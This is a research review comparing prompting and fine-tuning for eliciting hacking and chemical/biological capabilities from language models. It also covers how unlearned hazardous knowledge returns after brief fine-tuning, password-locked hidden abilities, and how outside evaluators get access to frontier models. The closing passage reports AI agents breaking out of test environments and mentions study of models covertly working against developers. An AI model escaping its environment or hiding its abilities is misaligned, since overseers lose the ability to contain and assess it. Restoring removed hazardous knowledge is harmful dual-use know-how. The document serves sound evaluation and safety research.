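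| Model and training set | InterCode CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Cyber-Zero | 41.8 → 64.8 (+23.0) | 1.6 → 6.3 (+4.7) | 5.0 → 10.0 (+5.0) | +9.9 |
| 14B, Cyber-Zero | 60.4 → 73.6 (+13.2) | 2.6 → 9.9 (+7.3) | 12.5 → 20.0 (+7.5) | +9.0 |
| 32B, Cyber-Zero | 65.9 → 82.4 (+16.5) | 4.7 → 13.5 (+8.8) | 5.0 → 17.5 (+12.5) | +11.4 |
| 8B, CTF-Dojo | 41.8 → 53.8 (+12.0) | 1.6 → 4.2 (+2.6) | 5.0 → 10.0 (+5.0) | +5.6 |
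| 14B, CTF-Dojo | 60.4 → 71.4 (+11.0) | 2.6 → 5.7 (+3.1) | 12.5 → 17.5 (+5.0) | +5.6 |
| 32B, CTF-Dojo | 65.9 → 83.5 (+17.6) | 4.7 → 10.4 (+5.7) | 5.0 → 17.5 (+12.5) | +9.9 |

Every model improved on every test. Some of the gains come from only a few exercises. The 32B model's 12.5-point gain on Cybench, for example, came from solving seven exercises instead of two. CTF-Dojo achieved 57% to 87% of Cyber-Zero's overall gain with about a twentieth as many transcripts, perhaps because its solutions had worked on real systems.

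It is uncertain whether the models in the CTF-Dojo comparison had the same number of attempts before and after training. The paper mentions three attempts per exercise, but every score corresponds to a whole number of solved exercises, which would be unusual for averages over three attempts. The scores before training are also identical to those in *Cyber-Zero*, which allowed one attempt.

In both studies, the models that were not fine-tuned had a good scaffold but no solved examples in their prompts, and neither study tried rewriting the prompt after a failure. The gains are therefore measured against plain prompting, and they might have been smaller against better prompts.

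More attempts don't seem to close the gap, at least not quickly. On the NYU exercises, the 14B model trained on Cyber-Zero solved 7.7% in one attempt when its answers could vary between attempts, while the untrained version solved 3.0% in two. Zhuo and colleagues allowed up to five attempts, and the trained models stayed ahead throughout on all three tests.

On InterCode CTF, an easier test, however, nine more attempts seem to have helped more than fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Cyber-Zero training raised the share of exercises that Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved in one attempt from 68.1% to 71.4%. Wei and colleagues appear to have used the same model, which solved 81% in ten plain attempts without fine-tuning. The scaffolds and exercises differ somewhat, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

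### Why this training probably teaches new skill

When a model trains on its own successes, the data contains only techniques it has already used, though training can make it use them more reliably. A stronger model's transcripts can include techniques that the student would never have found. Without hints, Qwen3-32B solved 17% of the CTF-Dojo exercises before fine-tuning, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 30%. When collecting transcripts, the researchers also gave the stronger models published human solutions as hints where they had them, so the students were learning partly from human experts.

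This may be how the best student, Qwen3-32B, surpassed its teacher, DeepSeek-V3. After Cyber-Zero training, Qwen3-32B solved 33.4% of all the test exercises, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 30.3% without hints. The student did better on the NYU exercises, 13.5% to 6.2%, but worse on Cybench, 17.5% to 27.5%.

The models' gradual improvement with more data also suggests that fine-tuning taught them something new. Password-locked models often regained most of a hidden ability after training on a single demonstration. The 14B model, by contrast, scored 19.8% after training on 100 CTF-Dojo transcripts, no better than the original's 20.1%, and reached 25.7% only with all 486. The 32B model improved almost in proportion to the number of transcripts. With a tenth of the Cyber-Zero exercises, the 14B model did slightly worse than the original on InterCode CTF, at 58.2%, and it rose to 73.6% with the full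 set.

Some of the gain nevertheless comes from restoring or revealing existing ability. The clearest case is a 7-billion-parameter model that another team had fine-tuned for software engineering. It scored 0% on every hacking test because it no longer followed the instructions properly. Cyber-Zero training raised its score on InterCode CTF to 46.2%. But the model it was built from scored 34.1% with no hacking training, so roughly three-quarters of the gain may only have undone the damage from the software engineering fine-tuning. The Cyber-Zero training transcripts also used the test scaffold's format, which could have helped every model a little.

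A clean test would train one copy of a model on its own successful transcripts and another copy on the same number from a stronger model, with the same scaffold for both. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhuo and colleagues ran this test. The self-training experiment used only 33 transcripts, and the 14B model gained nothing from three times as many transcripts from a stronger model, so self-training might have done better with more data. The source of the examples plausibly explains the difference in gains, but the amount of training probably contributed too.

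A stronger teacher does not always help either. The same approach did not improve gpt-oss, which may have had less to learn than the Qwen models because OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent.

These gains show how much a model can improve with a good teacher, but they overstate the original model's hidden ability. They may also overstate the added danger, because DeepSeek-V3 has open weights and an attacker could use it directly instead of training a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but it can do more than DeepSeek-V3 on only some exercises.

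### Larger training sets in 2026

The largest gains so far come from *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026). Little is known about the group, which describes itself as an independent team of seven at "Vera Praxis Lab". Six of them may be using pseudonyms, since their first names match those of the Mercury Seven astronauts mentioned in the title and their surnames are given only as initials.

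The team fine-tuned three Qwen models on 164,269 transcripts, mostly from stronger models. Their main test was CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that each require the agent to construct an input that triggers a flaw in real open-source software. They also report a combined score on three sets of CTF exercises (Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and the XBOW web security benchmarks). All the models used the Claude Code scaffold before and after training.

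| Model | CyberGym | CTF exercises combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75 → 51.29 (+41.54) | 33.23 → 46.23 (+13.00) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07 → 50.07 (+21.00) | 28.31 → 40.09 (+11.78) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51 → 63.24 (+8.73) | 45.51 → 52.21 (+6.70) |

The average gain was 23.76 points on CyberGym and 10.49 on the CTF exercises. The models that started lowest on CyberGym gained most, partly because they had more room to improve. But training also eliminated a larger share of failures there for the weakest model (46%) than for the strongest (19%). With only three models, this is only weak evidence that a strong model would gain less from the same training.

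The 41.54-point gain probably combines several effects. Before training, the 35B model solved a third of the CTF exercises but fewer than a tenth of the CyberGym tasks, so it may have handled the second kind of task badly. On a sample of 200 tasks, the original model submitted more than ten candidate inputs in 20 cases, and the trained model in two. Li and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the trained model builds better-targeted inputs before submitting any. That could reflect new skill, but familiarity must have helped too, because the training set contained tens of thousands of tasks of the same general kind. The training tasks and CyberGym also both draw on flaws in real software, and any overlap would inflate the gain further.

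Post-training by other teams has had mixed effects on hacking scores. Li and colleagues tested two models that different groups had built from the same Qwen model, which scores 19.68% on NYU CTF Bench. One scored 23.40% and the other scored 4.79%. An evaluator who trained a model on the wrong data could therefore conclude that it was less dangerous than before training.

### How the fine-tuned models compare with newer ones

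Li and colleagues gave several larger open-weight models the same CyberGym tests without training them further. DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 70.74%, GLM-5.3 solved 80.6%, and Kimi K3 solved 82.9%, all above the best Feyospace model's 63.24%. Developers of closed models report 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, though these figures come from different scaffolds. Developers may have trained any of these models on hacking, so the scores show only what is possible without further training by a user.

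The gap is wider on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack. None of the three Feyospace models reached either of the top two of the benchmark's five levels. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned a fourth Qwen model on this kind of task. After fine-tuning, it reached 19.05% of the benchmark's intermediate goals, up from 12.96%, but it didn't reach either of the top two levels. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model.

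Contamination of the training data may exaggerate such differences. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, lists this as a limitation of Cybench and similar tests, so Irregular also uses private exercises. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 lead the best Feyospace model on CyberGym by more than 17 points, and contamination would have to be severe to explain the whole gap.

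An attacker who can choose any model would usually gain more by downloading a better one than by fine-tuning a weaker one. Replacing the 35B Qwen model with Kimi K3 adds 73 points on CyberGym, while training Qwen on more than 160,000 transcripts adds 42, though Kimi K3 needs far more computing power to run. An evaluator can't switch models, because she has to find out what one particular model can do. If that model already solves more than 80% of CyberGym, fewer than 20 points are left for fine-tuning to add, so she needs harder tests to measure its full effect. None of these studies fine-tuned a model that strong.

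## Chemistry and biology: the same examples as prompts or as training data, and the return of removed knowledge

Direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning on weapons-related tasks are rare. The closest is in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, where Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B and also fine-tuned it on thousands of similar examples. Their best prompt closed 17.5% of the gap to a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fine-tuning closed 38.8%. In biology, fine-tuning has beaten prompting by much more, but only on models from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge.

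### Fifty examples in a prompt, 5,000 in training

The eight test tasks require detailed written instructions related to chemical weapons, though one is mainly about a biological agent. The examples were other chemistry questions with answers from Claude. Putting three examples in the prompt closed 15.4% of the gap, 20 closed 17.5%, and 50 closed 15.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the number of examples made no clear difference.

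The longest prompt held 50 examples because each takes up about 1,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and the model can read only a limited number at once. Fine-tuning used 5,000 examples, a hundred times as many. A longer prompt would probably not have helped much, since the results were already flat between 3 and 50 examples. But the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of far more data. Training on the same 20 examples used in the best prompt would separate the two. When Kaunismaa and colleagues varied the amount of training data, performance on some tasks stopped improving at 500 examples, while on others it kept improving up to 10,000.

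They also warn that the two results are not perfectly comparable, because the prompts used a differently prepared version of the data. A fine-tuning run on data much closer to the prompts recovered 49.4%, which widens the lead over prompting from 21 points to 32. Other versions of the training data recovered as little as 30.4%. The choice of training data could therefore change the result by 19 points, nearly as much as the original 21-point gain from fine-tuning over prompting.

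Both methods started from a version of Llama that no longer refuses harmful requests, so neither figure includes any gain from ending refusals. Removing the refusals also did little damage, so little of the gain from fine-tuning could come from repairing it. On a set of harmless chemistry tasks scored from 0 to 8, the original Llama averaged 0.87 and the non-refusing version 0.81. Fine-tuning raised the non-refusing version's average to 1.41. A score of 4 means an answer is as good as the reference answers, so the fine-tuned model's answers were still much worse.

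### How the grader changes the gain

Nobody carried out the instructions in a laboratory, so the results depend on how well a grader can judge them by reading. The main grader was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each answer with reference answers part by part. Kaunismaa and colleagues also used keyword rubrics, an older method that counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer. To check both methods, they had chemists choose the answer that would be more useful to a novice in each of 120 pairs.

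| | Comparison grader | Keyword rubrics | Preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the chemists | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Correlation with strength of their preference | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Planted mistakes caught | 50.9% | 10.5% | – |
| Gap recovered by the best prompt | 17.5% | 21.1% | – |
| Gap recovered by fine-tuning | 38.8% | 61.5% | – |

The rubrics matched the chemists' choices on only about four more pairs than picking the longer answer did, and were worse at predicting how strongly the chemists preferred an answer. Published, expert-checked procedures also scored about the same as Llama's attempts, with both containing about 40% of the keywords, while Claude's answers contained 82%. The published procedures were unusually difficult for the models, which probably makes the rubrics look worse than they are on the weapons tasks.

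Under the rubrics, fine-tuning beats the best prompt by 40 points instead of 21. This may be because the keywords came from answers by another Claude model. Llama could have scored higher by picking up Claude's vocabulary from the training data, without giving better instructions.

The comparison grader is clearly better, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes. The chemists also judged only four of the eight tasks. All four were about synthesis, where fine-tuning tended to help least, so much of the 38.8% comes from tasks where nobody had checked the grader against experts.

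Both graders tend to give longer answers higher scores. On the most sensitive task, Kaunismaa and colleagues estimate that doubling the length of Llama's answers could by itself look like a recovery of 44% of the gap. They controlled for length in the fine-tuning run that recovered 38.8%, but did not filter answers by length in the prompting runs. Two further fine-tuning runs, which seem to differ mainly in the length of the training answers, recovered 30.4% and 47.0%.

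### Signs that the training taught some chemistry

The hacking studies left open whether a model learns more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own, but the chemistry study included a similar test. When the researchers trained Llama on a similar amount of its own text, its score fell or rose only a little. Training on chemistry textbooks didn't help either. Llama had written both the questions and the answers in its own training set, so the gain required a stronger model's answers, or at least better questions.

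Better demonstrations can also draw out an ability that a model already has, as the password-locked models showed, and this probably explains some of the gain. Three examples in a prompt closed 15% of the gap, though they are too few to teach much chemistry. They may have helped by showing Llama how much detail to give. But fine-tuning also changed the model's knowledge. After training, the share of Llama's answers with a correct overall method rose from zero to 11% on one task and fell from 23% to zero on another.

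The subject of the training data also affected how much of the gap was recovered. Training on biology answers recovered 16.9% of it, and training on answers of similar length and format about the most closely related chemistry recovered about twice as much. Imitating Claude's style can't explain that difference. When the answers came from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the original gap. Llama's hidden knowledge was the same in both cases, so these percentages partly depend on which model wrote the answers.

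### Unlearned knowledge comes back quickly

Researchers can more easily tell whether fine-tuning reveals existing knowledge or teaches new knowledge when they know what knowledge the model contained beforehand. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model while leaving the rest intact. If a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the unlearning had only hidden it.

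Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover its score on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. They used five prompting methods and six tampering methods, which change the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning was especially effective. The table shows the best result of each type; guessing would score 25%.

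| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Grad Diff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Across the eight unlearned models, the best prompt added 4.5 points on average and the best tampering added 34. TAR, the one method that resisted tampering, had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

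The fine-tuning runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. With most of the methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The training text consisted of biology papers. The model could hardly have learned the answers to a broad exam from so few of them, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have been in the model already.

Che and colleagues saved the models at several stages of unlearning, which gave them 65 versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama to test. The better of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of them. Team members from the UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompting attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. An evaluator could therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, at least for models like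 these.

On the original Llama, which had not gone through unlearning, prompts added 5 points and tampering added only 1. Fine-tuning's large advantage after unlearning, like its advantage on the password-locked models, therefore doesn't show how much it adds to an ordinary model.

### Better prompts and later unlearning studies

In that comparison, each prompt had to work on every question, and none of the five prompting methods used solved examples. *REBEL* (2026) tested prompts that a program improves over many rounds, and reports success rates of up to 93% on 100 WMDP biology questions with unlearned versions of the same Llama model. That result would make prompting look as good as fine-tuning.

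The 93% success rate is unlikely to consist entirely of recovered knowledge, because the original model scored only 70% on the full biology test in the study by Che and colleagues. If a question counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, luck could explain much of the rate, since ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

Other studies from 2026 support the finding that fine-tuning undoes unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery of the removed knowledge after training on a few samples. Training on either the biology or the hacking part of WMDP also brought back knowledge from the other part. Hacking texts can't teach virology, so this is particularly good evidence that the unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

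*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. The researchers trained each model on 1,020 questions from the WMDP biology test itself and scored it on another 255. They stopped training once a model passed 60%, although the original model, before unlearning, had scored 51% on those 255 questions. A model that passed 60% had therefore learned something that unlearning had not removed, either biology or skill at this kind of question.

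Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy on a removed subject by repairing general damage to the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearning method had badly damaged Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the removed subject by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. An evaluator who tested only the hazardous subject might have concluded that the training had uncovered hidden knowledge of it.

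### Filtered knowledge has to be learned

Developers can also filter hazardous documents out of the original training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

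That 50% is only slightly above the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues found a model would score by always choosing the longest answer. A model could therefore gain about 20 points over guessing just by learning this strategy. All but one of the recoveries on the unlearned Llama models reached between 57% and 71%, which is too high for the strategy to explain, but it makes smaller gains on the standard test hard to interpret. To reduce the problem, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

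They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models showed substantial resistance to relearning throughout, while the unlearned Llama models had lost their resistance within 16 steps. The batch sizes and models differ, so the ratio of steps is only a rough guide. Still, a difference of several hundredfold fits the idea that the filtered models had to learn knowledge that the unlearned models still contained.

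O'Brien and colleagues distinguished missing knowledge from hidden knowledge more clearly by also fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains little of the missing material. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while models that had been through circuit breaking, which disrupts internal activations, quickly lost their protection. The results differed because training on unrelated text can disturb a mechanism that hides knowledge but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. An evaluator could run the same check on any model whose weights they can train, without collecting dangerous data.

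Prompting with 16 solved questions and with automatically found text helped the filtered models less than the unfiltered one. However, the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers included one in the prompt. A document in the prompt can therefore supply missing facts immediately, which is hard to do by fine-tuning, even with hundreds of millions of tokens.

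### What it costs to put the knowledge back

A determined attacker could afford 10,000 steps of training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run on the 6.9-billion-parameter model costs about $50 in computing. They also describe the 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, which is less reassuring than calling it "resistance". Data may be a greater obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

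Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79 and took tens of times more computing than for a model with 150 million. If that trend continues, filtering would protect large models better than small ones, though the costs here are still tiny.

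How much training a model needs depends on more than how much it has to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that actively pushed a 1-billion-parameter model away from medical knowledge. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, this model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as one that had only been through filtering, although both had started without the filtered material. A slow rise in score during fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model is learning something new, or that its developer has made the subject harder to learn.

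## Released models, and what developers and outside evaluators have done

Anyone can fine-tune Llama or Qwen, because their weights are public. The strongest models are mostly closed, so outsiders can fine-tune them only as far as their developers permit. METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 came closest to an outside comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on a closed model. Since then, developers have given outside evaluators access to unfinished models and models without safeguards, and, from autumn 2026, desks inside the companies. But there seems to be no published case of an outsider fine-tuning a closed frontier model for a dangerous task and comparing it with a well-prompted version.

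### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

A test score can go out of date if the developer, or someone who steals the weights, later improves the model. METR had suggested that evaluators add a safety margin to account for this. To estimate roughly how large the margin should be, METR built agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks.

The first part of the study measured OpenAI's own post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. In the same simple scaffold, the raw GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the version from June 2023 solved 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, based on unrounded scores, which is about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

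To improve the agent further, METR adjusted the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also trained a reward model to score possible actions. At every step GPT-4 proposed eight actions, and the agent took the one with the highest score. Together these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%.

The gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about zero to 16 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which probably narrows the interval somewhat, but the true gain could still be negligible or fairly large.

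Here METR fine-tuned only the reward model, a copy of GPT-4 trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. It did not change the weights of the GPT-4 that proposed the actions. The 8 points therefore measure the effect of a better scaffold with one trained part, and are weak evidence of how much the agent would have gained from training on the tasks. METR lists fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations among the obvious methods it did not try. OpenAI's training interface also limited METR to supervised fine-tuning, probably of only a small set of weights.

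METR concluded that evaluators should make sure a model can follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it, because a raw model may look far weaker than it could easily become. METR also tentatively concluded that once a developer has done this competently, it does not seem easy to improve the agent dramatically, though METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

The evidence for the first lesson is partly a comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. METR gave the raw model a worked example of how an agent behaves, and the model still scored only 5%. But METR had spent only a day or two on that prompt and thought a better one would probably shrink the gap. OpenAI's post-training was also broad, whereas task-specific fine-tuning concentrates on one skill. An evaluator who tests a released model today starts after that broad training, so the first score already includes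 the 26 points.

Scaffolding could also lower the score. METR ran two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, on the same GPT-4, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple agent. Using such a weak baseline can easily make the gain from fine-tuning look large.

Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities. By weight, 61% of the test was question answering and reasoning, 36% was programming and work on computer systems, 2% was hacking and 1% was AI research. The hacking portion was two exercises rated "Very Easy". METR wanted varied tasks that were easy to run, that the models had not seen before, and that agents of the time would sometimes solve. It was not trying to build a test of dangerous abilities, but it hoped that gains on these tasks would be informative about gains on dangerous ones.

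METR suggests that gains may be larger on dangerous tasks, because OpenAI had probably optimized the model less for them, which would leave more easy improvements. The choice of tasks could have inflated the measured gains. METR included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group, which favors tasks on which agents of about that strength get different results.

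Researchers have since fine-tuned the acting model itself, but those models had open weights, as in the hacking studies of the Qwen models and gpt-oss. For closed models, most of the public evidence is what developers choose to report.

### What developers promise

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, says that fine-tuning, tailored prompts or programs built around a model may better draw out its abilities, but it doesn't rank these methods.

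Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reviewed AI companies' testing commitments in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post from around 2025. He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for a dangerous ability, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. One commenter, whose team had helped start testing for dangerous capabilities in 2022, recalled warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning, and that colleagues had agreed fine-tuning would be added eventually.

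OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 are an example of such training. The case of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra is less certain, because the company's 2025 framework calls for fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, notes that the same framework lists sandbagging under "Research Categories", OpenAI's label for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Sandbagging is also the problem that a helpful-only model is least certain to solve.

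A developer's safety framework is a poor guide to its practice. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on weapons and hacking tasks in 2024, although Adler did not count it among the companies with a commitment to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. Most developers attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions, which makes it hard for an outsider to establish that a company has broken a commitment.

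The law may encourage this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised to fine-tune every model before testing it would take on a legal risk that a looser promise would avoid.

### Which versions people have tested

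Reports of helpful-only versions are easier to find than reports of task-specific fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave a helpful-only model to a panel of specialists before it launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios and judged how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

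A specialized product is an intermediate case. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for life-science research, and its safety tests include ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology test. Testing this model is progress, because Adler had complained that companies sometimes have specialized versions internally and do not seem to test them. Comparing such a model's scores with a general model's would give a rough idea of what specialist training adds. The comparison would still not show the worst case, because OpenAI built the model for useful science, and somebody who wanted a weapon would choose different training data.

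Outside evaluators have less access than developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers shared more, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence what the evaluators tested, when, and what they published. The paper defines four levels of assurance and says the best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors still depend heavily on what the company provides.

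OpenAI has for some years given outside testers more access than the public gets. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, it reported giving them early checkpoints of o3 (copies of the model saved during training) and the final release candidates. The testers included the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For GPT-5, OpenAI let groups working on biology and hacking test the model with and without its safeguards, and let several other groups read its unedited reasoning.

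SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several configurations of one checkpoint, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards in the model or the surrounding system. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological ability. An early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

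The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network whose designers had not planted a way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. Both models solved the network, the institute's hardest so far, so fine-tuning could at most have made them faster or more reliable on it.

| Model | Tester | Version tested |
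|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (2024) | Anthropic | Fine-tuned on weapons and hacking tasks |
| ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 (2025) | Specialists invited by OpenAI | Helpful-only |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI | Anti-refusal training, then task-specific fine-tuning |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Filter for biological content switched off |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic | Helpful-only snapshot for several scores |
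| GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026) | OpenAI | Specialized for life-science research |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | Several, including one without biological safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Hacking safeguards switched off |

In the two clear cases of training a model for a dangerous skill, Claude 3 and gpt-oss, the developer did the training. Developers may also do such training without reporting it, and Google and Amazon may have different practices from OpenAI and Anthropic.

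A version without safeguards removes most of the effect of refusals but does not show what task-specific fine-tuning would add.

Time also limits what outside evaluators can do. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It had GPT-5.5 for one week. A team with its data ready could complete a small fine-tuning run in that time, but it would hardly have time to write expert demonstrations, try several training settings and check the results as well.

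### Why outsiders reviewed the training of gpt-oss

When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst case, it asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiment. In its account of external testing, the company explains that few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such training. Independent tests would therefore probably not have shown the worst case, and OpenAI thought the reviewers' time was better spent checking its claims.

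This argument is reasonable for large reinforcement learning runs but much weaker for small ones. A single demonstration or a few training steps were often enough to bring back locked or unlearned abilities, and an outside team could run experiments of that size through an ordinary training interface. These experiments might reveal an ability that prompting had missed, though they would not show what a well-funded attacker could teach a model.

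The review gave outsiders an unusual look at a fine-tuned closed model. METR received preliminary results and transcripts from OpenAI's o4-mini after malicious fine-tuning, but did not train a model itself. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, including 5 of the 7 on drawing out the model's abilities but only 2 of the 6 for additional tests.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report also relied on documents and conversation. The nonpublic evidence METR received consisted of existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can show whether a developer's reasoning is consistent, but finding out whether better training would have raised a score requires training the model.

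Even if an outside evaluator fine-tuned an OpenAI model on a dangerous task, OpenAI's contracts would complicate publishing the results. In published excerpts from these contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of any model version not yet released to the public, and work that evaluators produce using it. Evaluators must submit publications to OpenAI for written approval. The fine-tuned version would presumably never be released, so its scores could be published only if OpenAI agreed. OpenAI has approved critical reports before, and says that payment never depends on an assessment's results.

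### The embedded agreements of autumn 2026

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests had often come too late. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

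Frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began with a team from METR, which it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Employee-like access could include fine-tuning, since employees fine-tune models all the time, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that it does. The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned a different subject, how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competing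 developers. For the same reason, a developer might object to a detailed account of how an evaluator had trained its frontier model.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organizations. The details below come from the evaluators and from long extracts of the announcement that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

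| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Answers from the run's checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, and computing power for its own tests |
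| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Models' internal activity, studied by embedded researchers |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | A handful of models with unedited reasoning, selected tests, and many earlier transcripts |

None of the four projects is about biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI says this phase focuses on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. That focus is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, but the projects will not measure the elicitation gap on weapons tasks.

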